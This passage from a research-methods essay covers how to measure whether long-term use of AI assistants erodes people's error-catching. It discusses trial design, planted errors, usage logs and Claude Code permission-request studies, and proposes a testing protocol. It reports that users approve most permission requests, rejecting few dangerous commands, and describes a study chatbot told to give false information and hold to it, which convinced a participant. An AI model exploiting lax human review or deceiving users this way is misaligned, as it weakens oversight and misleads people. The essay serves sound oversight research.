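With teams of 6.2 and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1.26, or 26% more people.

### Why randomising tasks gives the wrong answer

METR randomised tasks instead of people, a common design in the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed. It works well if using AI on one task doesn't affect how people do the next. If habits build up, the trial can't compare full use with none, because everyone does some tasks with AI and some without.

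In the earlier example, habituation makes people 10 points more likely to accept an assistant's output, whether it is right or wrong. A trial that switches the assistant on for a random half of their tasks gives them half the exposure. In Wang and Baiocchi's simplest model, acceptance then rises by only 5 points, so the trial would show half the true fall in the catch rate and half the true gain in accuracy, 4 points instead of 8.

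A longer trial makes this error worse, because the gap between half exposure and full exposure grows as habits form. The direction of the error depends on the habit. A trial with half the exposure makes the assistant look more helpful than it would be in full use if people get fed up with its mistakes and start to ignore it, and less helpful if they gradually learn when to trust it.

Randomising tasks is more precise, since each person provides both assisted and unassisted results. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing acceptance, the double wedge needed more than about 830 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than task randomisation when full use raised acceptance by 10 points, and more than about 175 when it raised acceptance by 20. But a task-randomised trial of any size cannot separate out habituation without further assumptions about how behaviour changes.

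### How many people the study needs

Suppose each person judges 20 wrong outputs in a prompted test, the average catch rate is about 50%, and people's true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. Scores will vary partly because people differ and partly because 20 outputs are a small sample of what each person can do:

variance = 0.15² + (0.5 × 0.5)/20 = 0.0225 + 0.0125 = 0.035

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Those two choices give the numbers 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula. For a difference of 5 points,

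people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.035 / 0.05² ≈ 220.

If 70% stay until the end, the study has to recruit 220/0.7, or about 315 people per group. Trattner warns that dividing by expected retention gives only a starting point, because the retention rate is a guess. Detecting a 10-point difference requires only about 55 people per group before allowing for dropout, because doubling the difference cuts the number needed to a quarter.

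Other versions of the study need many more people. In an unprompted test with two wrong outputs per person, the variance rises to 0.0225 + 0.25/2 = 0.1475, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 925 people per group. In the full double wedge, only 18% of participants start at month 6, so getting 220 of them for the prompted test means keeping about 1,200 people in total. That requires recruiting about 1,700 people, compared with 630 for a two-group study of habituation.

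These numbers apply to averages. A single person's score is too noisy for them or their manager to judge whether they have got worse. Someone who truly catches half of all errors will usually score between 30% and 70% on 20 wrong outputs. The difference between two such scores has a margin of error of about 31 points, so a fall from 60% to 40% could easily be luck.

Baseline scores can reduce the number of people the study needs, because they account for some of the existing differences between people. If baseline and final scores correlate at *r*, the study needs about 1 − *r*² times the original number. Here *r* can't exceed about 0.64 (0.0225/0.035), even if nobody's ability changes relative to anyone else's, because chance affects both scores so much. At that limit, the study would need about 130 people instead of 220.

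The saving will usually be smaller, because a baseline test on the assistant's outputs would give newcomers experience with it. Their baseline test could instead involve finding mistakes in work written by people. If scores on that test correlate at 0.5 with final scores, the study needs about 165 people per group. Records of past work can also help. Dillon and colleagues had at least four months of data from before anyone received Copilot, which made their estimates much more precise.

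The study also needs enough distinct errors. Both groups judge the same outputs, so an error that is hard for everyone lowers both scores equally, but months of use may affect people's ability to catch some errors much more than others. Suppose the habituation effect averages −5 points but varies between errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 20 distinct errors, the choice of errors adds ±6.6 points of uncertainty (1.96 × 15/√20), enough to hide the effect however many people take the test. With 200 distinct errors, this falls to ±2.1 points, even if each person judges only 20 of them.

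### What can go wrong, and how it shows

*Practice from the tests* creates a gap between long-term users who have taken every test and those who take their first at month 6. Suppose the first group catches 55% of errors, the second 45% and newcomers 50%. Comparing the first group with newcomers would suggest that months of use had helped, when in fact practice raised the group's score by ten points and months of use lowered it by five. The main comparison should therefore be between long-term users and newcomers who are all taking their first test.

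*Dropout* can undo the benefits of random assignment. Suppose 220 of 315 long-term users finish the study and catch 50% of errors, the same as the newcomers. If the 95 who left would have caught only 40%, the true rate for the whole group is 47%, and the results hide a three-point loss. Uneven dropout between groups is a warning sign. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 26% of the one-day group left before the final survey, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, perhaps because members of the one-day group earned only $5.71 for abstaining while the others could earn $80.

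Even if both groups have the same dropout rate, the results can be biased, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Researchers should compare the baseline scores of those who left and those who stayed, then calculate how badly the missing people would have had to score to change the conclusion. They should also pay both groups equally for taking tests and keep testing people who have stopped using the assistant.

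Some people assigned to use the assistant for months will barely use it. In Dillon and colleagues' study, workers assigned Copilot used it in 41% of weeks on average, and some people in the comparison group obtained licences. Dropping the light users would leave a self-selected group, so the main analysis should compare people by the group they were assigned to. Researchers can then divide the difference in outcomes between the groups by the difference in their rates of regular use, which estimates the effect on people who became regular users because of the assignment. In Dillon and colleagues' study, the assigned group spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group, which gave an estimated reduction of 3.6 hours for people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks.

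*Other assistants* can give the comparison group the same habits as long-term users. Among the ChatGPT users whose chat histories Sehgal and colleagues studied, 76.5% also used another AI service more than once a month. If half the newcomers have already stopped checking because of another product, a 10-point habituation effect will look like 5 points. In that case, newcomers who use other assistants heavily should score more like long-term users than newcomers who don't. Newcomers aren't randomly assigned to use other assistants, so this comparison can only suggest how much the measured effect has shrunk. Researchers should record all participants' use of other AI throughout the study, because people may forget it by the end.

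*Model updates* affect every group at once, so they tend to change everyone's scores around the release date, though they may lower long-term users' scores more than newcomers'. A developer could keep participants on one version for six months. The results would be easier to interpret, but they would describe a version that nobody else was still using.

*Secret AI use* can spoil any test people are supposed to take unaided. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions to online studies. They found AI help in only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of it. The 1% doesn't include help from other AI services. Multiple-choice tests offer little protection, because about half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

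If an average of 1% of participants secretly used AI help, the results would change little. If that help raises someone's catch rate from 50% to 90%, secret use by 1% of a group adds 0.4 points to the group's average. But heavy ChatGPT users were more likely to get help, so secret use may be more common among an assistant's long-term users than among newcomers. If 10% of the long-term users cheated, their group's average would rise by 4 points, which would hide most of a 5-point loss in their ability to catch errors.

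Researchers running online studies can guard against forbidden AI use by blocking pasting and looking for typing without pauses or corrections. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) excluded the results of one participant who barely paused or backtracked, because the researchers couldn't tell whether this was an AI user or a very confident writer. Supervision works better. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students worked on the researchers' computers while supervisors noted any forbidden AI use, and a later survey asked which tools they had used. In a semester-long trial, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), students took the delayed test on paper during a supervised exam.

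A study that can't supervise everyone's tests could supervise a random sample. If people tested at home score much higher than those supervised, secret help is one possible explanation. People may also try harder when supervised, which would make the difference in scores smaller.

*Fatigue* makes the catch rate fall over the course of a session. Randomizing the order of outputs keeps fatigue from affecting some errors more than others, but fatigue can still bias the comparison between groups if one group tires faster. Researchers can check for this by comparing the groups on only the first half of the test. Boredom with the whole study is harder to separate from habituation, because both can make people check less. If long-term users taking their first test do as badly as those who have taken every test, boredom with the tests is unlikely to be the reason.

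### When "no significant change" means no change

A study that finds no statistically significant difference between long-term users and newcomers may have been too small to detect one. *Equivalence testing* can show that any difference is too small to matter, using a margin that researchers set in advance, as Trattner advises.

The right margin depends on the work. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs a team reviews each week are wrong, a 5-percentage-point fall in the catch rate means two or three more missed errors a week. A team checking drug doses should choose a smaller margin than one checking marketing copy.

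With a margin of 5 points, researchers calculate a 90% interval for the difference and check that all of it lies between −5 and +5. They use a 90% interval instead of the usual 95% because the method consists of two tests, one ruling out a large loss and the other a large gain, each with a 5% risk of error. Trattner recommends reporting the 95% interval as well, to show the uncertainty in the estimate.

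With the variance of 0.035 from the earlier example, four possible results would be:

| People per group | Estimated change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −1 | −8.0 to +6.0 | −6.9 to +4.9 | Unclear |
| 220 | −1 | −4.5 to +2.5 | −3.9 to +1.9 | Any change is smaller than 5 points |
| 220 | −4 | −7.5 to −0.5 | −6.9 to −1.1 | A loss, possibly of more than 5 points |
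| 1,000 | −2 | −3.6 to −0.4 | −3.4 to −0.6 | A loss, but of less than 5 points |

The first two studies have the same estimate, which is not statistically significant in either, but only the larger study is evidence that little has changed. In the last study, the change is statistically significant but too small to matter by the standard the researchers set.

Showing equivalence may take more people than finding a difference. If the true effect of months of use is zero, a study needs about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that any change is smaller than 5 points. If the true effect is a 2-point loss, which is still within that margin, the study needs about 480 per group.

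## Measuring inside a live product

A developer could measure error-catching without a separate study by planting errors where users will see them or by analysing records of how people use the assistant. Airports have planted fake threats among real luggage since the 1990s, and their experience shows what this method can and can't measure.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

*Threat image projection* adds stored X-ray images of weapons to images of passengers' bags. The idea predates airport screening. *One year later* (Schwaninger and Wales) quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar operators and factory inspectors. *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes trials planned for the US aviation authority to find out whether fake threats could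 improve screeners' performance as well as monitor it.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering 1,199,838 fake threats and 728 screeners. The software added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. A screener who suspected a threat pressed a button and learned at once whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without it.

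The researchers calculated how many fake threats it takes to measure one person. A score's *reliability* is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences, as opposed to chance. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

So if 100 fake threats give a reliability of 0.7, it takes about 400 to reach 0.9. The airport's records fitted this formula well, but the numbers needed grew over the four years:

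| Reliability | Fake threats per screener, first half-year | Fake threats per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few fake threats for their scores to reach 0.8. The number of fake threats needed rose because the average hit rate climbed above 90%, which left little room for differences between screeners.

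Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) had earlier found the same problem in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, when they compared screeners' hit rates on odd and even days. For 333 screeners of cabin bags, who caught nearly all the fake threats, the two rates correlated at only 0.33 even after seven months. For 74 screeners of checked luggage, who saw harder images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six.

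People using an assistant would encounter planted errors much more slowly. If 3% of outputs contained a planted error, someone who reviewed 20 outputs a day would take about eight months to encounter 100 planted errors. A developer should therefore measure catch rates for groups rather than individuals. If 10,000 users each encounter one planted error and half of them catch it, the margin of error on the group's catch rate is about one percentage point, provided the errors are varied enough.

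Scores on fake threats predict performance on real objects. Buser and colleagues compared these scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items past the screeners. A screener whose hit rate on fake threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the smuggled item. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the fake threats. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but not for estimating how many real weapons get through.

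Unrealistic images seem to explain only a little of that gap. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on stored images from their own airport, with and without a fake threat. Threats that lay at an odd angle to the rest of the luggage were easier to spot. They estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

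False alarms are harder to measure. When a screener stops a bag with no fake threat in it, the software can't determine whether the screener made a mistake or found a real weapon or an oversized bottle of liquid. An assistant's developer would have the same problem, because a user who objects to an output without a planted error may have found a natural one. The checked-luggage system solved this by also inserting images of bags known to be harmless. A developer could similarly insert outputs that experts have confirmed are correct.

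### A test that trains people

A developer would want to explain a long-term change like the rising hit rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers couldn't. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the fake threats, since the airport was replacing as little as 10% of the images each year.

The fake threats may also have provided some of the training, because they make threats more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Laboratory evidence suggests that this kind of training works partly by making people more willing to object. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening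 Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each case.

Feedback can also mislead people. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fake threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn it contains no fake. Users who had found several planted errors might likewise relax after learning that an output contained none.

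Planting errors often would train users to catch them, which would distort the measurement. Planting one or two per person over several months should change users' habits much less, and a large product has enough users for this to provide sufficient data.

### Why planting errors in real work is riskier

Adding a fake bomb to the X-ray image of a bag endangers nobody, but a wrong figure planted in a real memo could reach a client. The developer could correct the memo when the user tried to send it, but that would be too late if the user had already read the figure out over the phone.

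It is also harder to tell when a user has missed an error. A screener must decide on each bag within a set time, but a programmer may accept a faulty patch in the morning and catch the error when she tests it in the afternoon. Counting the acceptance as a miss would understate how many errors she catches.

Planted errors also make the assistant less reliable. If it is normally wrong 2% of the time, adding errors to another 1% of its outputs gives users 50% more errors. Users would then have good reason to check more, and if they did, the experiment would have changed the behaviour it was meant to measure.

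An experiment by Anthropic avoided the worst of these risks. The company's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how 1,053 paid testers worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

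The testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but people who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, such a low catch rate on an obvious danger raises serious concerns about permission requests.

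### Safer drills

*Opt-in drills* are the simplest option. Users agree to check an occasional, clearly labelled practice output for errors. The label keeps them from mistaking it for real work, but it also makes the drill a prompted test.

*Errors revealed before use* come closest to the airport system. The product plants an error in a live output, then stops the user from copying, sending or running it, explains the error and supplies the correct version. This can measure unprompted checking. It is safe only if the product controls every way of using the output, and no product can stop someone from remembering what they have read, so developers should plant only errors that would do no harm if the user remembered or used them. They should also reveal each error by the end of the session, even if the user hasn't tried to use the output. Permission requests suit this design best, because the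 product can show a command without running it.

*Replays* show users old outputs from tasks they have already finished, some unchanged and others with a planted error, much as Riz à Porta and colleagues did with stored luggage images. The material is realistic, missed errors do no harm because the work is already done, and the unchanged outputs allow the developer to measure false alarms. But users will probably realise they are being tested, and they may remember the original. Long-term users may also have harder tasks to replay than newcomers. A fair comparison needs both groups to judge the same outputs, which means showing some people's work to others.

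Replays are best for measuring what people can catch, because they can't damage work in progress. Revealing errors before use is worth the extra risk only when the developer needs to know what people catch unprompted and the possible harm is trivial.

### What usage logs leave out

Usage logs are cheaper than drills and already cover millions of sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used them to see how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.)

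Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch for trouble instead of approving every step. That is plausible, but the company also mentions other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input from them, and new users start with settings that require them to approve each action.

Most interruptions may be unrelated to errors. In Anthropic's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users wanted to take the next step themselves.

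The rise in interruptions fits both better and worse checking. Suppose that, out of every 100 turns, these things happen:

| | New users | Experienced users, checking better | Experienced users, checking less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Turns that go wrong | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong turns interrupted | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 30% | 60% | 20% |

The logs contain only the first row. Without knowing which turns went wrong, nobody can calculate the last one.

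The rise in automatic approval is just as ambiguous. A programmer who stops approving individual commands may review the finished code more carefully or not look at it at all.

The same problem affects Anthropic's finding, published in August 2026, that users approve 97% of permission requests. The company suggests that many people approve them by reflex, and notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. But plans involve matters of taste, while most commands are routine. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. Users who reject exactly those 30 catch all of them, and users who reject 30 at random catch about one, but both groups approve 97% of requests. The experiment with paid testers makes the second case more believable, but it could do so only because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

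Product changes can also make a trend hard to interpret. Anthropic began making automatic checks the default for many users in August 2026, so a later rise in sessions without manual approval may be a poor measure of users' trust. The remaining approval requests are also unrepresentative. By June, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, so the people who trust Claude most may see the fewest requests.

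A developer can fill in the missing rows by having experts check a sample of outputs. Suppose users object to 60 of 1,000 outputs and accept 940. Experts find that 22 of the 60 were wrong, then check 200 of the accepted outputs and find eight errors. That implies about 38 errors among all 940 accepted outputs, so users caught 22 of about 60 errors, or 37%. The estimate is rough because the sample contained only eight errors, and the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 57%. It also covers only the errors these users happened to encounter, so it can't by itself show whether months of use have changed their ability to catch errors.

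Anthropic added some outcome data to its logs by having a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. But users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and the flagged sessions don't show how many dangerous commands people had already stopped.

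### Linking behaviour to missed errors

Logs would be more useful if developers knew which behaviours go with missed errors. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a single-session experiment that looked for such behaviours in 77 people. Participants ranked items for surviving on the Moon and in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and stick to it when challenged. A browser extension recorded every click, scroll, keystroke, copy and paste.

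The researchers cut the recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar ones, and looked for groups linked to especially high or low overreliance. They found five patterns:

| Task | More overreliant people | Less overreliant people |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute without editing | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text |
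| Article and trip | – | Read the task closely at the start |
| Ranking | Returned to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small edits in specific places |
| Ranking | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | – |

In the last pattern, a pause and a follow-up question were associated with more overreliance, so a developer who counted them as checking in a log could be misled. One participant described explaining their disagreement to the chatbot, "and it convinced me".

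The link between pasting and overreliance may come partly from the scoring. For the article and the trip, the researchers scored overreliance by how many planted errors remained in the final text. Someone who pastes whole paragraphs will keep more of these errors than someone who writes a short summary from scratch, even if neither notices any. Time pressure could also have caused both the pasting and the missed errors. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance.

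Their method is still a good way to validate log signals. A developer could record the same behaviour among users who have agreed to take part in drills, then test whether it predicts missed errors among people whose data wasn't used to find the pattern. If it does, the developer could track the signal in ordinary use without planting more errors.

The developer would have to repeat the validation with long-term users, because the relationship between a behaviour and catching errors may change with use. Suppose newcomers paste without editing 40% of the time, and catch 20% of errors when they do and 50% otherwise, for an overall catch rate of 38%. If long-term users paste without editing 70% of the time, the developer would infer from the signal that the catch rate had fallen nine points, to 29%. But if long-term users have learned which outputs are safe to paste, and so catch 40% of errors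 even when they paste without editing, the true rate has risen five points, to 43%.

### Who stays, and what they work on

Long-term users are the people who didn't leave, so a trend can appear even if nobody changes, a problem known as *survivorship bias*. Suppose 800 of 1,000 new users are cautious and let an agent run unsupervised in 10% of sessions, while the other 200 do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If all 200 of the bolder users reach 750 sessions but only one in six of the cautious ones does, the average among the remaining users is 40%. These invented numbers reproduce almost the whole rise in Anthropic's data.

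The most experienced users in Anthropic's analysis were unusual. The analysis covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and appeared in the data five months later. Reaching 750 sessions in that time takes about five every day.

Comparing the same people's early and late sessions removes this bias. Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot study shows how much that can matter, since frequent users differed from the start but individuals changed little. The comparison still leaves out anyone who quit. If people tend to quit after a missed error embarrasses them, those who remain may be better at catching errors, or may just have been luckier.

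The tasks people use the product for also change. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled, to about 20%. No test exposes a misleading paragraph the way a failed test often exposes a bad bug fix.

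A change in the mix of tasks can look like a change in supervision. If people always interrupt 3% of turns on easy tasks and 11% on hard ones, increasing hard tasks from a quarter of turns to three-quarters raises the overall rate from 5% to 9%. Developers can correct for this by calculating the rate for each kind of task and averaging the rates with the same weights in every period. This doesn't correct for changes within a category, such as a move from small deployments to large ones.

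### Privacy and consent

Researchers usually have to read an assistant's outputs to find out which were wrong, and those outputs may contain patients' records or a company's unreleased code. In the February study, privacy limits prevented Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the sessions, so they relied on Claude to classify them. The sessions re-graded for the August article came only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. People with the most confidential work may be the least likely to opt in, and the errors they miss may be among the most serious.

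Drills need separate consent, since someone who lets a company analyse their chats hasn't agreed to receive false information. Asking for consent also warns people that errors are coming. A developer could weaken the effect of that warning by asking once, then planting an error in a randomly chosen week over the next six months. People who agree may still be more careful, or more confident, than those who refuse, so the results may not apply to people who didn't volunteer.

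Airport screeners know their employer is testing them, and in the European Union a low score leads to extra training. An assistant's developer has no such authority over its users, but their employers do, and may ask for individual results. With only a handful of planted errors per person, those results would mostly reflect chance. The developer should promise in the consent form to give employers only group averages, and should delete individual scores once it has calculated the averages.

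## A protocol a developer could adopt

A developer can begin with a test that costs a few thousand dollars and add more expensive studies if the results justify them. The protocol proposed here has three levels. Its parts come from studies that have worked elsewhere, but nobody seems to have tried them together.

| Level | Design | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
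| One | New and long-term users take the same tests every three months, and the developer links their scores to usage logs | Whether long-term users catch fewer errors than new ones, and which logged behaviours go with missed errors | Whether months of use caused the difference |
| Two | Consenting new users get either the ordinary interface or one cognitive forcing design at random, with tests at months 0, 3 and 6 | Which interface leaves people better at catching errors | Whether using the assistant at all made them better or worse |
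| Three | Workplaces give staff access on randomly staggered dates, and an outside evaluator runs the tests | The habituation effect in those workplaces | Whether the same happens in other jobs or with other assistants |

### Level one: a repeated panel

Every three months, the developer tests 220 people in their first week with the assistant and 220 who have used it for at least six months. Both groups judge the same outputs. Paying participants $15 an hour for a 45-minute test costs about $5,000 per round. Groups of this size can reveal a gap of about six percentage points in the catch rate. If participants agree, the developer also links their scores to their usage logs.

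The panel can't show that months of use caused a gap, because people choose how much and for how long they use an assistant. The same problem arose in a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 981 people to nine combinations of chatbot mode (text or one of two voices) and conversation type. In the paper's revised version, the assigned combination made no significant difference to loneliness or emotional dependence on the chatbot, but people who chose to use it more fared worse. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

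Inviting some of the newcomers back every three months helps a little. If people who stay for six months already caught fewer errors in their first week than those who left, months of use can't explain the whole gap. The developer should keep returning participants' later scores separate from the scores of people taking their first test, since returning participants have had practice.

Developers replace their models so often that a six-month result may apply to a product that no longer exists. The panel is better suited to this than a single long study, because each round can include the current model's errors and newcomers judge them too. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask whether to retest after every system update or change of staff. Four rounds a year plus one after a major release would cost about $25,000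 in payments, so retesting this often is affordable.

### Level two: the ordinary interface against one forcing design

Given the single-session results, showing users the evidence before the answer is a good design to try. On one output in five, the user sees what the assistant found, records a judgement, and only then sees the assistant's conclusion. This suits fact-checking or code review better than work in which people want a finished draft.

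Extra steps could drive users away. If the step takes 30 seconds, a team that reviews 1,000 outputs a week spends 500 minutes on it. De Jong reports that people in an earlier experiment engaged with a forced step when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. He also expects experts to find it tedious when a system withholds advice they could evaluate directly.

Researchers should therefore let participants turn the step off, and report how many do so and how many in each group stop using the product. They should keep testing these people and count them in the group they started in.

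The lost time also helps to set the smallest effect that matters. If 50 of the team's 1,000 outputs are wrong, a five-point rise in the catch rate would catch 2.5 more errors a week, with 40 minutes lost for each. That is worth it if a missed error takes more than 40 minutes to fix, which seems likely for a bug in released software and unlikely for a typo. Five points is a reasonable default, but a team should choose its own figure before the study starts.

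| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three months before | Experts build the item bank. Researchers pilot it and register the outcomes and decision rules |
| Month 0 | 630 new users take the first test in the ordinary interface. Software then assigns half of them to the forcing design |
| Month 3 | Second test, with new outputs |
| Month 6 | Third test, with new outputs, and a full explanation of the study |
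| Month 9 | Publication |

Each 45-minute test has two parts. For the first 15 minutes, participants do an ordinary task with 20 short outputs, one of them wrong, and nobody mentions errors. At months 3 and 6, they do this part in the interface they normally use. For the other 30 minutes, they look for errors in 30 outputs, ten of them wrong, and rate how sure they are about each. Everyone does this part in the same ordinary interface, so a difference between the groups reflects the lasting effects of six months with each design. After each test, participants get corrections for the errors they saw.

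That leaves less than a minute per output, which is enough to review a paragraph or a small patch but not a contract. Longer outputs would need longer sessions or more people.

The *primary outcome* is the catch rate on the prompted test at month 6, compared between everyone assigned to one interface and everyone assigned to the other. The plan assumes that 70% of participants, or about 220 per group, stay to the end. With ten wrong outputs per participant, instead of the 20 in the earlier sample-size calculation, the study can detect a difference as small as 5.8 points. Adjusting for month 0 scores lowers this to about 5.3 points if those scores correlate with the final ones at 0.4.

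The unprompted part is much weaker. With one wrong output per person, the study has a good chance of detecting a difference between groups only if the difference is at least about 13 points. Participants also know after month 0 that the study is about errors, so their later "unprompted" scores will probably be too high.

A second sample solves both problems. The developer assigns another 4,480 consenting new users to the same two interfaces and gives them only the 15-minute unprompted task, once, at month 6. If 70% of them remain, the sample is large enough to detect a five-point difference. The developer should state in the consent form that users may see deliberate errors at some point, but not when.

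The payments for the main tests come to 630 × 3 × 0.75 hours × $15, or about $21,000. The other figures in this table are rough guesses, meant to show which costs are large:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main tests | 630 people, three 45-minute tests, $15 an hour | $21,000 |
| Second sample | 4,480 people, one 15-minute task, $15 an hour | $17,000 |
| Bonuses for finishing | $50 each for 441 people | $22,000 |
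| Item bank | 200 pairs of correct and faulty outputs, three expert hours each, $60 an hour | $36,000 |
| Staff | One person-year | $200,000 |
| Total | | $296,000 |

Professionals would cost more. At the $50 an hour that METR paid programmers in its second round, the main tests alone would come to about $71,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but a small firm may not, and could instead run only level one or share an item bank with other firms. Langer and colleagues point out that empirical tests of oversight also need people trained in psychology or user research, whom a small firm may not employ.

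### Decision rules

Researchers should write down before month 0 how they will interpret every possible result. In level two, the figure to interpret is the ordinary interface's catch rate minus the forcing design's. With a five-point margin, the result on each test is:

- *equivalent* if the 90% interval lies entirely between −5 and +5
- a *loss* if it isn't equivalent and the 95% interval lies entirely below zero
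- a *gain* if it isn't equivalent and the 95% interval lies entirely above zero
- *unclear* in all other cases.

The two tests together give five conclusions:

| Prompted test | Unprompted test | Conclusion | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Any result | Loss of skill | Offer practice without the assistant, and adopt the forcing design |
| Equivalent or gain | Loss | Lapse in checking | Adopt the forcing design, or give people more time and reason to check |
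| Equivalent or gain | Equivalent or gain, with a gain on at least one test | Improvement | Keep the ordinary interface |
| Equivalent | Equivalent | No difference that matters | Choose the interface that users prefer |
| Any other combination | | Unclear | Test more people, and make no claim either way |

Suppose the prompted difference is −1 point (90% interval −4.1 to +2.1) and the unprompted difference is −8 points (95% interval −11.5 to −4.5). The developer would conclude that there is a lapse in checking, because people with the ordinary interface can find errors about as well as the others when prompted but do so less often without a prompt.

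A lower catch rate on the prompted test counts as a loss of skill only if sensitivity, measured by dₐ, falls too. If dₐ stays within a margin set in advance, people have become more willing to accept the assistant's answers, and the developer should respond as it would to a lapse. If the result for dₐ is unclear, the developer should conclude that the catch rate fell for an unknown reason.

In level two, a "loss" is measured only against the forcing design. In level three, the same table compares long-term users with first-time users, so a loss means that months of use left people worse at catching errors than first-time users.

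Unclear results will be common. Even if the two interfaces have exactly the same effect, the main panel has only about a two-in-three chance of showing equivalence on the prompted test. Trattner treats "unresolved" as a valid result and argues that researchers must be able to report it without changing their standards after seeing the data. Because the rules use two tests, the risk of a false finding on at least one is closer to 10% than 5%. Researchers should either correct for this risk or report it.

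Measuring people's ability to catch errors still seems worthwhile, even though automatic checks may already make human ones unimportant for some tasks. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automatic check blocked 89% of them, while paid testers rejected 13.6%. However, *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), predicts that any high-stakes action prompted by automated filters will eventually involve a person's confirmation.

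The objection is partly a prediction about catch rates, and the protocol can test that part. If people catch only one error in ten after six months with either interface, the developer should stop relying on them to catch errors and invest in automatic checks. If they catch most errors, removing human review would be a mistake.

### Level three: staggered access and an outside evaluator

Level three needs an employer that is about to introduce the assistant. The employer randomly assigns teams to start using it immediately or six months later. At month 6, everyone takes their first error-detection test, on the late starters' first day with the assistant. The difference between the two groups' scores is the habituation effect.

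With teams of about six people, this takes roughly 790 recruits. Estimating the skilling effect as well requires additional groups that stop using the assistant, which raises the total to more than 2,000. Few employers are that large, so several would have to take part. Trattner warns against withholding assistance in real high-stakes decisions from people who would normally be entitled to it. A hospital should therefore use past cases or simulations to study how staff perform without the assistant.

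Persuading employers to wait is the hardest part. Alibaba waited only four weeks, and Microsoft's comparison group soon asked for access. A developer could offer a lower price for starting late. It could also settle for a three-month delay, which would show less about long-term use but which employers might accept.

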